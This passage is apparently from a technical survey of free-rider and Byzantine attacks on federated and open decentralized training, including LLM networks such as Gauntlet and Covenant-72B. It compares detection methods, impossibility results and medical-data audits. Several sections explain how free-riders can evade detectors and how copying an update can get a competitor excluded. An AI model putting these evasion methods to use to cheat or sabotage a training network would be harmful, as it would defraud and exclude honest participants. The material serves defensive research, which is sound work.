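A hospital with a valid credential can still send an update without having trained. Lin, Du and Liu (2019) explain in *Free-riders in Federated Learning* that a client may do this because it lacks suitable data or is unwilling to expose it, or because it wants to save computing power. Free-riders do not intend to damage the model, but they slow training. If half the clients contribute nothing, the average update is half as long, and the honest clients need more rounds to get the same result.

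### What a free-rider can send

A free-rider can send nothing, random noise, or a reworked version of the last average update. It can recover that average by subtracting the previous model from the current one, if it kept the previous model. If it can see what other clients upload, it can also copy one of their updates.

The table shows how each choice looks to a server with 100 clients when the true gradient barely changes from one round to the next. As before, $m = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 100$, the batch size is 10, and every client has the same kind of data.

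| What the client sends | Length | Cosine with an honest client | Cosine with another free-rider doing the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest update | 3.3 | 0.09 | – |
| Nothing | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Random noise | any | 0 | 0 |
| Last round's average | 1.05 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Last round's average plus noise | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| A copy of one client's update | 3.3 | 1 with that client, 0.09 with the rest | 1 if both copy the same client |

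An empty update can be detected by its length, which is zero. In a model with a million weights, random noise has a cosine very close to 0 with any honest update, so it stands out when honest clients have a cosine of 0.09. It would not stand out among the honest language-model workers described earlier, whose cosines were close to 0 for most of training.

The reused average is more similar to each honest client's update than the honest updates are to one another, because averaging has removed most of the gradient noise. Multi-Krum would rate it the best update in the round, since its squared distance from each honest update is about 10, compared with 20 between two honest updates. FoolsGold would also give it full weight if only one client sent it, but would give zero weight to two clients that sent identical copies. If the free-riders add noise to their copies, cosine similarity no longer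 distinguishes them from honest clients.

### An anomaly detector for updates

Lin and colleagues looked for free-riders with a small neural network instead of a fixed similarity rule. They started with an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct each client's update. Unusual updates should be harder to reconstruct. But in a test with 100 clients, the one free-rider, which sent very small random numbers, had the lowest reconstruction error, probably because numbers close to zero are easy to reproduce.

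Lin and colleagues next tried DAGMM, an existing anomaly detector. It combines the compressed update with two measures of reconstruction error, one of them a cosine, and estimates how unusual the combination is. DAGMM caught the random updates, but when the server's learning rate was low, it missed a client that reused the last average. That client's update pointed in a similar direction to the honest ones but was much shorter. Lin and colleagues then added the standard deviation of the update's entries as an input and called the new detector STD-DAGMM. In every test they reported with a single free-rider, it caught the free-rider, whether the clients' MNIST digits were shuffled or sorted.

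Detection was harder when 20 free-riders each added their own noise to the reused average. STD-DAGMM ranked free-riders above honest clients with an AUC of 0.96 early in training and 0.91 near the end, compared with 0.89 and 0.85 for DAGMM. No threshold separated the two groups completely, and both detectors got worse as the share of free-riders rose, as expected of methods that look for rare updates.

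These tests used a network with about 200,000 weights. A detector that must learn to reconstruct every client's whole update needs a lot of computation for larger models, and it has very little training data in a system with only ten clients.

### Honest cosines fall as training goes on

In 2021, Zhu, Shu and colleagues, in *Advanced Free-rider Attacks in Federated Learning*, worked out how similar honest updates should be when clients hold IID data. Each client's dataset is a finite sample, so each has a slightly different best model. Let $C$ be the distance from the starting model to the best shared model, divided by the typical distance from a client's own best model to the shared one. If training closes the gap to the shared model at rate $\lambda$, then after $t$ rounds

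$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{C^2}{C^2+e^{2\lambda t}}.$$

For $C = 10$, the similarity starts at 0.99, falls to 0.5 when the gap is a tenth of its original size, and reaches 0.01 when the gap is a hundredth. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{2\lambda t}$ gives the earlier formula $m/(m+\zeta^2)$, where the shared part $m$ now decays and the client-specific part $\zeta^2$ doesn't. Two honest clients with IID data therefore end up sending nearly perpendicular updates.

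Zhu and colleagues compared each client's update with that of one randomly chosen client, in tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 50 honest clients and 1, 50 or 150 free-riders. On IID data, cosine similarity, length and standard deviation together exposed the simpler free-riders, including those that reused the last average unchanged. Free-riders that imitated the cosine similarity and length predicted by the theory looked like honest clients on all three measures, and DAGMM could not separate the two groups either.

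The theory does not cover highly skewed data, where honest updates have no predictable geometry. Zhu and colleagues expect such data to help free-riders, because a fake update is harder to detect when honest updates are spread over a wide region.

### RFFL and the removal of honest clients

RFFL, a 2021 defence by Xu and Lyu, gives each client a reputation based on how well its update agrees with the combined update, and expels clients whose reputation falls below a threshold. In 2022, Wang, Chang and colleagues tested it in *Assessing Anonymous and Selfish Free-rider Attacks in Federated Learning* with ten honest clients and 1, 5 or 15 free-riders. The free-riders trained once on public data and afterwards extrapolated from the models they received.

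The table gives the share of honest clients that RFFL expelled, averaged over the three numbers of free-riders and several ways of dividing the data:

| Optimizer | MNIST, baseline | MNIST, new free-riders | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, new free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 10.00% | 61.67% | 15.56% | 37.78% |
| AdaBelief | 11.11% | 40.56% | 5.56% | 23.33% |
| SGD | 3.33% | 12.22% | 6.67% | 23.89% |

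In the worst case, RFFL expelled an average of 61.67% of the ten honest clients, probably because free-riders contribute to the combined update that RFFL uses as its standard. When 15 of 25 clients are free-riders, the combined update mostly reflects them, and an honest client looks like the exception. Wang and colleagues average over runs with 1, 5 and 15 free-riders, so this figure does not show how RFFL performs against a small minority. When the free-riders prepared on MNIST for a CIFAR-10 task, the share expelled with Adam fell to 19.44%, close to the baseline.

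### Comparing a client with itself

The checks so far depend on the other clients, which is why they weaken when many of them are free-riders. Hong, Feng and colleagues, in *Detecting Free-Riding Attack in Federated Learning Based on Gradient Backtracking*, published in 2024, compare each client's update with one that the same client sent earlier:

1. The server picks an early round, before the model has converged, and stores that round's model and every client's update.
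2. In a randomly chosen later round, it sends out the stored model again in place of the current one.
3. It computes the cosine between each client's two updates and flags the client if the value is below 0.1.
4. It discards the test updates and continues training from the current model.

In a test round, the server resends a model from an earlier round. An honest client starts from the same weights and uses the same data both times, so its two updates differ only through the randomness of training. A client that submits random noise gives a cosine near 0 between its two updates. A client that reuses past averages gives a negative cosine. It computes its "update" by subtracting the last model it received from the one it was just sent, which in a test round is the older of the two, so the update points back toward higher loss.

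Hong and colleagues chose the threshold using 200 runs on MNIST with ten honest clients and ten free-riders. The honest clients' cosines were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 on IID data and between 0.3 and 0.6 on skewed data. The cosines for reused averages were between −0.3 and 0, and adding noise raised a few of them to just below 0.1.

Skewed data made the honest clients easier to recognise here. Two updates from the same client share its client-specific part, so their expected cosine is $(m+\zeta^2)/(m+\zeta^2+\sigma^2/b)$, the same as for two clients in the same group. With the numbers from the table above, that is 0.09 for IID data and 0.33 when $\zeta^2 = 4$.

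With IID data, the check detected every free-rider and flagged no honest client, even when 40 of the 50 clients were free-riders. With 20 clients and several free-riders, it wrongly flagged 0.46% of honest clients on average, compared with about 16% for a variant of DAGMM. On skewed MNIST data, it flagged no honest clients, and its lowest detection rate was 99.43%. Hong and colleagues chose the threshold on MNIST, so the results on CIFAR-10 are better evidence, and the same threshold produced no errors there.

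These free-riders did not know about the test. A client that recognised the old model could respond differently in that round. The test also uses up one round of everyone's training and needs the same clients to come back, which phones rarely do.

### Looking for traces of training data

In *FRIDA*, Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) look for direct evidence that a client trained on data. They build four tests from techniques that attackers use to extract private information from updates.

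For two of the tests, the server gives every client the same 100 labelled examples, called canaries, to train on after its own data. The loss test measures how well each client's trained model fits the canaries. The cosine test compares the client's update with the gradient of each canary and with the gradients of similar examples that the client never received. If the update is no closer to the canary gradients than to the others, the client probably did not train on the canaries.

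The other two tests use the last layer of each client's update to estimate the mix of labels in its data. The consistency test checks how much this estimate changes from round to round, since an honest client's data stay the same. The diversity test checks whether the estimate is a blend of the average mix and a uniform one, which is what a reused average plus noise would produce.

Recasens and colleagues compared these tests with simpler measures, including the cosine between each update and that of a randomly chosen client. In the main experiment, eight clients trained AlexNet, an image network with 62 million weights, on CIFAR-10. One client was a free-rider of the kind Zhu and colleagues designed. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of free-riders caught. The last row is the score for accusing all eight clients in every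 round.

| Test | IID | Moderate skew (α = 1) | Strong skew (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary loss | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Canary cosine | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Label consistency | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Label diversity | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Length of the update | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Cosine with a random client | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Accusing everyone | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

On skewed data, the cosine between clients did slightly worse than flagging every client as a free-rider. The canary tests and the consistency test also lost most of their usefulness under strong skew, and under moderate skew, update length detected free-riders better than all four FRIDA tests. Results were better on CIFAR-100, where the diversity test scored at least 0.98 in all three columns because the dataset's 100 classes give it more labels to compare.

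The canary cosine was the strongest test in a larger IID experiment with 100 clients and a small network. Against the same kind of free-rider, it scored 0.93 with 10 free-riders, 0.94 with 20 and 0.97 with 40, while STD-DAGMM fell from 0.71 to 0.45 to 0.00. STD-DAGMM looks for outliers, so it needs free-riders to be rare. The canary cosine doesn't, because it tests each client separately.

A free-rider that trained only on the canaries passed the cosine test, but the loss test still distinguished it from honest clients. When honest clients added noise to protect their data, the canary tests scored at most 0.25, and the label tests still worked against some kinds of free-rider but not others. The label tests also reduce privacy, because they require the server to estimate what each client's data contain.

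### Who copied whom

FRIDA's canaries would not expose a client that copies an honest client's update. All clients receive the same canaries in each round, so the copy has the same traces of training as the original.

Cosine similarity would find the copy easily. In the running example, two honest clients' updates have a cosine of 0.09 because each client has its own gradient noise. An exact copy has the same noise as the original, so their cosine is 1. Even if the copier adds noise with the same norm as the update, the cosine is about 0.71.

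Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are both symmetric (for example, $\cos(a,b) = \cos(b,a)$), so they can show the server that two updates match but not which client did the work. FoolsGold would give both clients zero weight, so a client could copy a competitor's updates to get that competitor excluded.

Telling a copied update from the original requires information from outside the updates. A reliable record of upload times would help, because a copy cannot come before the original. The server could also check which client's data the update fits.

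In ordinary federated learning, copying another participant's update is difficult because clients send their updates only to the server. Open networks for training language models are more vulnerable to copying because peers need each other's updates to keep their models synchronized and often earn money for contributing.

### Gauntlet: paying for useful updates

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system for scoring participants, called peers, in a training network that anyone can join without approval. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in tokens. Peers upload compressed pseudo-gradients to cloud storage, which records the time of each upload, and the network ignores uploads made outside a short window at the end of each round. Validators, who stake tokens as a deposit, score the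 peers.

The main measure is how much a peer's pseudo-gradient $\Delta$ reduces the model's loss $L$ on a random sample $D$ of the training data:

$$\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D).$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model and $\beta$ is a step size, set smaller than the learning rate because one peer's contribution is noisier than the average across peers. The scores vary a lot between rounds, but the ranking of peers within a round is more stable. Gauntlet therefore feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to get a long-run rating for each peer.

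A copied update gets the same loss score as the original, since the score depends only on the update, the model and the sample. To catch copiers, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own part of the training data in each round. The validator computes the loss score on the peer's assigned data and on random data, and records only which is larger:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}(\Delta, D_{\text{random}})\big).$$

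The number $\mu$ is a running average of +1s and −1s, and $\gamma$ sets how slowly it changes.

For a small step, the loss falls by about $\beta$ times the inner product of the update and the gradient on the test data. Suppose peer A trains on its assigned batch and peer C copies A's update. With $m = 1$ and $\sigma^2/b = 10$, the expected reductions are:

| Peer | On its own assigned data | On random data | Sign of the difference |
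|---|---|---|---|
| A, which trained | 11β | 1β | + |
| C, which copied A | 1β | 1β | + or − about equally often |

A's update contains the noise of A's batch, so it fits that batch especially well. C's assigned batch is different, and A's update fits it no better than any other data. A's $\mu$ therefore rises toward 1 and C's stays near 0. Gauntlet multiplies $\mu$ by the rating, so C's score stays near zero as well. (The published algorithm keeps only the sign of each entry before taking the step. This changes the numbers but not the argument.)

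The test gets weaker as batches grow, because A's advantage in this example is $\beta\sigma^2/b$. With batches of 10,000, A would score 1.01β on its own data and 1β on random data, so the validator would need many rounds to tell A from C. Two accounts run by one party could also upload the same update, trained on both of their assignments, and both would pass. Cosine similarity would expose this at once. Gauntlet instead discourages it by squaring the scores before dividing the reward. If splitting a party's computing power between two accounts halves each account's score, the two together earn about half as much as one account would.

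Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. Validators evaluated five peers per round. The network rescaled the updates of the 15 highest-scoring peers to the same length and combined them with equal weight. The model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the same as their conventionally trained model after the same number of steps. During the first half of training, the loss fell faster than in the conventional run, which suggests that some peers processed more data than the standard script required.

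In the paper's simulations, the rating favours a peer that trains on twice as much data and penalises one that has fallen three steps behind. The simulations did not include a peer that copies updates, so the case for the assigned-data test rests on the reasoning above. The paper also acknowledges that a peer can do harm with a single bad update before its score drops.

### Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported in *Covenant-72B* (March 2026) that they had used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Each peer needed at least eight high-end GPUs and took 30 local steps per round. Gauntlet selected up to 20 updates per round and scaled them relative to their median length so that no peer could dominate. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre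 and released in 2023. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on HellaSwag, with 80.6% against 84.3%.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and 16.9 had theirs included. Among the other 7.5 were peers that failed a check, peers suspected of copying and peers whose updates were not good enough. The run shows that an open network can produce a competitive model, but because the report does not separate these groups, it is unclear how many free-riders Gauntlet caught or how many honest peers it turned away.

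Two features of the run probably make the assigned-data test less sensitive. Peers can be assigned overlapping data, so a copied update may partly fit the copier's data. Each update also covers 5,760 sequences (30 local steps of 192), or nearly 12 million tokens, so it contains little noise specific to its data.

### Psyche: recomputing a peer's work

Psyche, a training network from the company Nous Research, checks work more directly by having another participant repeat a peer's computation on the same data from the same weights and compare the results. The results will rarely be identical, because computers round numbers at every step and GPUs may add them in a different order, so the check accepts results that are close enough.

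Comparing updates works much better when the checker recomputes a client's update from the same batch than when it compares two honest clients with different batches. The recomputed update contains the same gradient noise as the original, so the expected cosine is almost 1 instead of 0.09. A client that submitted a copied update, noise or a reused average would clearly fail. A low cosine doesn't show which of the two updates is fake, but the checker knows that its own is genuine.

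The disadvantage is that every check repeats work someone has already done. Checking a random sample reduces the repetition. If a network recomputes 5% of a peer's submissions, a peer that always cheats has a 92% chance of being caught within 50 rounds. But a peer that trains on extra data or improves its settings would also fail the check. This is Lidin and colleagues' main objection to checking exact computations, and they designed Gauntlet to reward such peers. Psyche did not rely on recomputation alone, since its 40-billion-weight training run accepted only approved participants.

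### SENTINEL: comparing signals with a running average

Some models are too large for one peer to hold, so pipeline parallelism gives each worker only a few consecutive layers. In every training step, a worker passes its layers' outputs, called activations, to the next worker and later receives gradients back. A false activation or gradient spoils the work of every worker further along.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifier nodes between the stages of the pipeline. At each stage, several workers hold the same layers and process different batches. A verifier keeps one running average of the stage's activations and another of its gradients. It measures how far each new signal is from the matching average in four ways, including the share of entries whose sign has flipped. A warm-up period with only honest workers establishes what is normal, and the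 verifier then adjusts its thresholds as training proceeds.

The verifier flags distances that are too far above or below the median. In principle, this also catches a worker that returns something too close to the average, as happened with the reused average in federated learning. The tests included workers that sent constants, random values or their own past signals.

A single unusual signal gets a worker banned only if it is extreme. Otherwise, the verifier bans a worker after five violations and removes one violation from its record after 100 clean steps. When the verifier finds a bad signal, it also alerts later stages so that they don't attribute the fault to the honest workers who received the signal.

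Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion weights on as many as 176 workers and report F1 scores above 0.9. Across more than 75 attack setups, the verifiers caught the most damaging attacks more reliably than the weak ones. This is good for the model's quality, but free-riders may be harder to catch because they try to save work without doing visible damage.

The method also assumes that honest workers at the same stage produce statistically similar signals. This is easy to arrange when the network assigns the training text, and Gauntlet relies on the same arrangement when it expects peers' updates to have similar lengths. It is harder when participants, such as hospitals or phones, train on their own data.

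## What goes wrong when honest participants hold different data

Krum, FLAME and the median are all designed to find an update that most clients agree on. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows with a small example that such an update may not exist. An odd number of honest clients each hold either +1 or −1, split as evenly as possible. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median output +1 or −1.

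Suppose seven honest clients send gradients, four of −1 and three of +1, and Krum is set to tolerate two attackers. The mean is −0.14 and the median is −1. Krum scores each client by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, and it outputs the gradient with the lowest score. A client with −1 has three identical neighbours and scores 0. A client with +1 has only two identical neighbours and scores 4, because its third neighbour is at a squared distance of 4. Krum therefore outputs −1. If one client switches from −1 to +1, the mean moves only from −0.14 to +0.14, but the median and Krum's output both jump from −1 to +1.

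None of these clients sent a value that represents the whole group, so a rule that picks one client's value cannot give the right answer. Larger batches don't help, because each client already reports its own data exactly. Karimireddy and colleagues contrast this with IID clients that use tiny batches, where the same rules also go wrong but larger batches fix the problem.

### Failure without an attacker

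Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with no attackers. They gave each digit about half as many images as the one before, then sorted the images by digit and divided them equally among 24 clients (the paper's main text says 20). About half of the clients held only the most common digit, and a quarter held only the next one. The seven rarest digits all went to the last eighth of the clients. The table compares this split with a shuffled one. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

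| Rule | Shuffled (IID) | Sorted by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |

The accuracies understate the damage because the test images had the same imbalance. A model that recognised only the three most common digits would score about 88%, and one that recognised only the top two would score 75%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models trained with the three robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits.

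Taking the median of client updates can keep a model from learning a digit, as the example of a single weight shows. Suppose 20 clients train an untrained softmax classifier. Each client holds images of one digit, with two clients per digit and all digits equally common. Some pixel has brightness 1 in images of 3s and 0.5 in all other images. For the weight that links this pixel to the digit 3, the two clients with 3s propose an increase of 0.9 and the other 18 propose a decrease of 0.05 (before multiplying by the learning rate). The average is +0.045, which strengthens the link, but the median is −0.05, which weakens it. The median is also −0.05 for the weights that link this pixel to the other nine digits, so all ten weights change equally, which does not help the model tell digits apart.

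### Copies of one honest client

The second experiment used equally common digits and added attackers that only copy honest updates, which Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack. Five of 25 clients were malicious, and the other 20 held the sorted digits, about two clients to a digit. The attackers watched the honest updates for about one pass over the data and worked out the direction in which those updates varied most. In every later round, all five sent an exact copy of the honest update that reached furthest in that direction.

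| Rule | Shuffled (IID) | Sorted by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |

Krum's accuracy falls from 90.36% on shuffled data to 37.33% on sorted data, with the five copiers present in both cases. The table therefore does not show how much sorting alone would have lowered accuracy. Accuracy is lower throughout than in the first experiment, probably because these runs lasted 600 steps instead of 4,500.

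Copying works on sorted data because it lowers the Krum scores of the copied updates. Suppose all updates have length 1, with clients that hold the same digit sending identical updates and clients with different digits sending perpendicular ones. With 25 clients, five of them attackers, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. The copied digit has seven identical updates, so each has six neighbours at distance 0 and twelve at a squared distance of 2, for a score of 24. Any other honest client has one identical neighbour and scores 34. Krum picks the lowest score, so it chooses the copied digit. A model trained on one digit alone would reach about 10% accuracy, so Krum must have used several digits over the run, perhaps partly because the attackers could change their target between rounds.

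Plain averaging resists the attack better because the copies only change how much weight each client gets. The copied client's weight rises from 1/20 to 6/25, and the other 19 honest clients still contribute.

No test on a single update can reject the copies, because each one is identical to an honest update. Comparing pairs reveals that six updates are identical but not why, as with the three hospitals that share a patient database.

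Attackers may also look more typical than honest clients. In another test on sorted digits, Karimireddy and colleagues ran Krum on 20 clients, a few of which were attackers training on flipped labels. Krum chose an attacker almost every time. The attackers had access to the whole dataset, whereas each honest client had examples of only one or two digits, so the attackers' updates probably lay closer to the middle of the group than any honest update.

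### The error that no rule can remove

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule can, in general, separate unusual honest clients from attackers. Their proof constructs two situations in which the server receives exactly the same information.

Ten clients want to agree on a number $x$. Each has a loss of $\tfrac12(x-a)^2$, where its preferred value $a$ is 0 for nine clients and 10 for the other.

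- If all ten are honest, the best answer is their average, 1.
- If the tenth client is an attacker that pretends to prefer 10, the best answer is 0.

Any rule must give the same output in both situations. The safest output is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in each. Training for longer or using exact gradients doesn't help, since the example has no noise.

In general, the squared length of the remaining gradient is at least about $\delta\zeta^2/4$ in one of the two situations, where $\delta$ is the fraction of Byzantine clients and $\zeta^2$ is the heterogeneity. In the example, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\zeta^2 = 9$ if everyone is honest, so the formula gives 0.225, close to the exact value of 0.25. Halving either $\delta$ or $\zeta^2$ halves the unavoidable error. Karimireddy and colleagues also show that existing rules can reach an error of this order after pre-processing the updates, so the bound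 cannot be raised by more than a constant factor.

Errami and Bergou (2022) write in *Linear Scalarization for Byzantine-Robust Learning on Non-IID Data* that attackers and skewed data both cause the server to receive conflicting updates. They add that discarding the outliers can also exclude minorities whose data differ greatly from everyone else's.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separate the error caused by gradient noise from the error caused by heterogeneity. Their analysis covers any rule with a robustness coefficient $\kappa$, which limits how far the rule's output can be from the honest average. If clients send their latest gradients, both noise and heterogeneity leave an error that never disappears. If each client instead sends a running average of its past gradients, known as momentum, the lasting error from noise vanishes. The error from heterogeneity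 remains, and Ruan and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable for this kind of training. Larger batches also remove only the noise.

One of two ways around the impossibility result is to use information from outside the updates. Ruan and colleagues' theory excludes methods such as FLTrust, in which the server has its own clean dataset. In the example, a single trusted client could settle whether 10 is a plausible preference.

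Using a model large enough to fit all the clients' data can also help. The proof that attackers can keep training from the optimum assumes that honest clients' gradients still differ at the best shared model. With a large enough model, those gradients all shrink to zero together, so an attacker that keeps sending large gradients becomes easier to detect. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the true optimum, provided there are few enough attackers. In their experiments, widening a small network reduced the differences between clients' gradients relative to the shared gradient. But a larger model doesn't help when clients label the same images differently, as in Sattler and colleagues' swapped-label groups.

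### Why fewer than half can be too many

The original theory for Krum and the median suggests that a server can tolerate any number of attackers below half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that the limit is lower when clients' differences grow with the shared gradient. They use the same bound on heterogeneity as Gaucher and colleagues, $\zeta^2 \le G^2 + B^2 m$. No algorithm can then guarantee a bounded error unless

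$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The limit is one half for $B^2 = 0$, a third for $B^2 = 1$, a quarter for $B^2 = 2$ and a tenth for $B^2 = 8$.

The formula follows from counting only the clients whose data are relevant to a given part of the model. Suppose 12 clients train a model and three are attackers. Of the nine honest clients, three have relevant data and send an update $v$ of length 1, while the other six send zero. The attackers send $-v$. The server receives three copies of $v$, three of $-v$ and six zeros, so it cannot tell which group of three is honest. The attackers need to match only the number of honest clients that have relevant data.

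The honest average here is $v/3$, so $m = 1/9$. The average squared length of the honest updates is $1/3$, so $\zeta^2 = 1/3 - 1/9 = 2/9$. This gives $B^2 = 2$ and a limit of a quarter, equal to the attackers' share of 3 in 12. The sorted-digit experiment by Fung and colleagues had the same structure, with two sybils outvoting the one client that held images of 1s.

The error grows quickly on the way to the limit. Below it, Allouah and colleagues show that the squared length of the remaining gradient can be forced to be at least

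$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

With 20 clients and $B^2 = 2$, this is $0.04\,G^2$ for two attackers and $0.25\,G^2$ for four. With five attackers the denominator is zero, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

Allouah and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single MNIST digit, and one to nine attackers who reversed the sign of their updates. They averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, then combined the results using Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean (which drops the most extreme values of each weight) or the geometric median. Every rule stopped converging once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients, which happened at four attackers. A limit of a quarter corresponds to $B^2 = 2$, but $B$ is hard to measure on real data, so the experiment supports the direction of the theorem better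 than its exact formula.

Some proportional heterogeneity comes only from having little data. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) tracks how clients' gradients differ during training on a regression problem. The part of the difference tied to the model's current error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of fresh examples each client uses per round. Using more examples can therefore raise the share of attackers that training can tolerate in such problems, although the clients' underlying data distributions stay the same.

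### Four to six hospitals

Most of these experiments split a standard dataset artificially among dozens of clients. Malkani instead used three medical datasets with their natural divisions: heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions, and skin lesions at six centres. Malkani's audit compared plain averaging with seven robust rules in 54,214 training runs. It included rules based on distances, medians and clipping, but none based on cosine similarity.

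Some rules do not apply to groups this small. Bulyan, which picks candidates with Krum and then trims their extreme values, needs at least seven clients for one attacker. Trimming sometimes leaves so few values that the trimmed mean becomes the median.

| Rule | 4 hospitals, 1 attacker | 6 hospitals, 1 attacker | 6 hospitals, 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | valid | valid | valid |
| Geometric median | valid | valid | valid |
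| Centred clipping | valid | valid | valid |
| Trimmed mean | same as median | valid | same as median |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Bulyan | invalid | invalid | invalid |

With four hospitals and two attackers, no rule is valid. The table covers only rules that count each hospital once. Weighting hospitals by their number of patients adds another way for a rule to fail, as with the skin centre that holds 53.4% of the images.

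When a large hospital attacks, the model loses that hospital's honest data and is also damaged by its bad updates. To separate the two effects, Malkani trained each model a third time without the attacking hospital, keeping every other hospital's random batches identical. The gap between the normal run and the leave-out run is the effect of the missing data, and the gap between the leave-out run and the attacked run is the damage from the attack itself. The table gives both gaps, in percentage points, for attacks by the largest hospital in each dataset. The measure is accuracy for heart disease, accuracy averaged over the lesion types for skin, and, for breast cancer, how often the model correctly predicts which of two patients survives longer.

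| Rule | Heart, hospital with 41% of patients | Breast cancer, region with 29% | Skin, centre with 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −8.2 data, −7.2 attack | −3.8 data, −18.8 attack | −10.6 data, −8.5 attack |
| Median | −19.1 data, +0.3 attack | −4.4 data, −3.6 attack | −7.5 data, −3.8 attack |
| Geometric median | −15.0 data, −1.4 attack | −6.2 data, −6.9 attack | −7.7 data, −3.3 attack |

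Nearly all of the median's loss on the heart data comes from the missing patients, as does about two thirds of its loss on the skin data. Without the leave-out run, the median would have looked broken even though it had blocked most of the attack. On the breast cancer data, where the largest region holds a smaller share, the attack accounts for about half of the loss or more.

The data-loss figures also give an idea of the harm a false positive can do. Wrongly removing the largest heart hospital has much the same effect as leaving it out, about 19 points under the median. The loss can be larger for the removed hospital's own patients. When Malkani evaluated each leave-out model on the missing hospital's test patients, the worst losses were 34.4 points on the heart data and 42.0 on the skin data.

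Removal is not the only way to lose influence. In runs without attackers, Malkani measured how much each hospital contributed to the combined update compared with an equal share. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping gave the least influence to hospitals whose updates were furthest from the combined one. That was not always the smallest hospital:

- On the heart data, the Swiss hospital, with 30 patients, got between 0.49 and 0.66 of an equal share.
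- On the skin data, the centre with 9,930 images got 0.48 of an equal share from the median and 0.43 from the geometric median. The centre with only 351 images got more than one and a half times its share.
- Krum often chose the Canadian region in the breast cancer data, which had only 40 patients. Its score was 69.0 without any attack, compared with 82.0 for plain averaging.

On the skin data, Krum never chose the largest centre and reached 23.2% without an attack, while plain averaging reached 49.6%. So a rule can satisfy the condition on the number of clients and still be a poor choice for those clients.

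Malkani trained only small linear and logistic models, and the breast cancer test set contains only 32 deaths. The effects could differ in size for larger networks. A cosine check ignores length, so it might also discount different hospitals.

### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues included cosine-based defences when they tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They divided the data among clients either IID or as Dirichlet mixes with α = 0.5, and used two training methods, one in which clients sent gradients and one in which they sent pseudo-gradients. This gave 2,040 combinations in total.

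The table gives the final accuracy averaged over eight attacks, most of them untargeted. Each cell gives the IID figure, then the non-IID figure. FoolsGold has no scores on CIFAR-10 because its runs ended in errors.

| Setting | Plain average | Krum | FoolsGold | FLTrust | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradients | 71.2 / 47.0 | 70.4 / 45.5 | 85.1 / 81.1 | 95.4 / 88.3 | 94.4 / 55.0 |
| MNIST, pseudo-gradients | 75.1 / 56.5 | 72.0 / 45.8 | 73.4 / 41.5 | 93.3 / 90.8 | 85.9 / 70.9 |
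| CIFAR-10, gradients | 57.4 / 51.1 | 65.8 / 43.9 | – | 75.4 / 69.3 | 74.6 / 51.7 |
| CIFAR-10, pseudo-gradients | 63.5 / 56.8 | 73.7 / 57.5 | – | 72.7 / 70.8 | 75.3 / 68.0 |

When clients sent gradients on MNIST, skewed data reduced FLAME's accuracy the most, from 94.4% to 55.0%. Krum did slightly worse on non-IID MNIST than plain averaging, which has no protection. FLTrust lost the least overall, but its server had the clean dataset it depends on, with the same distribution as the clients' data. When the share of attackers on MNIST rose from 10% to 48%, FLTrust's average accuracy fell by about one point and Krum's by about 35.

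The mimic attack did much less harm here than on sorted digits. With gradients on non-IID MNIST, average accuracy across the defences was 93.7% with no attack and 91.2% under the mimic attack. This may be partly because clients with a Dirichlet mix at α = 0.5 usually hold several digits, so copying one client distorts the training data less.

For attacks that poison the training data, Zhang and colleagues report both accuracy and attack success. These are the averages over seven attacks on MNIST, again with the IID figure first:

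| Defence | Accuracy, gradients | Attack success, gradients | Accuracy, pseudo-gradients | Attack success, pseudo-gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
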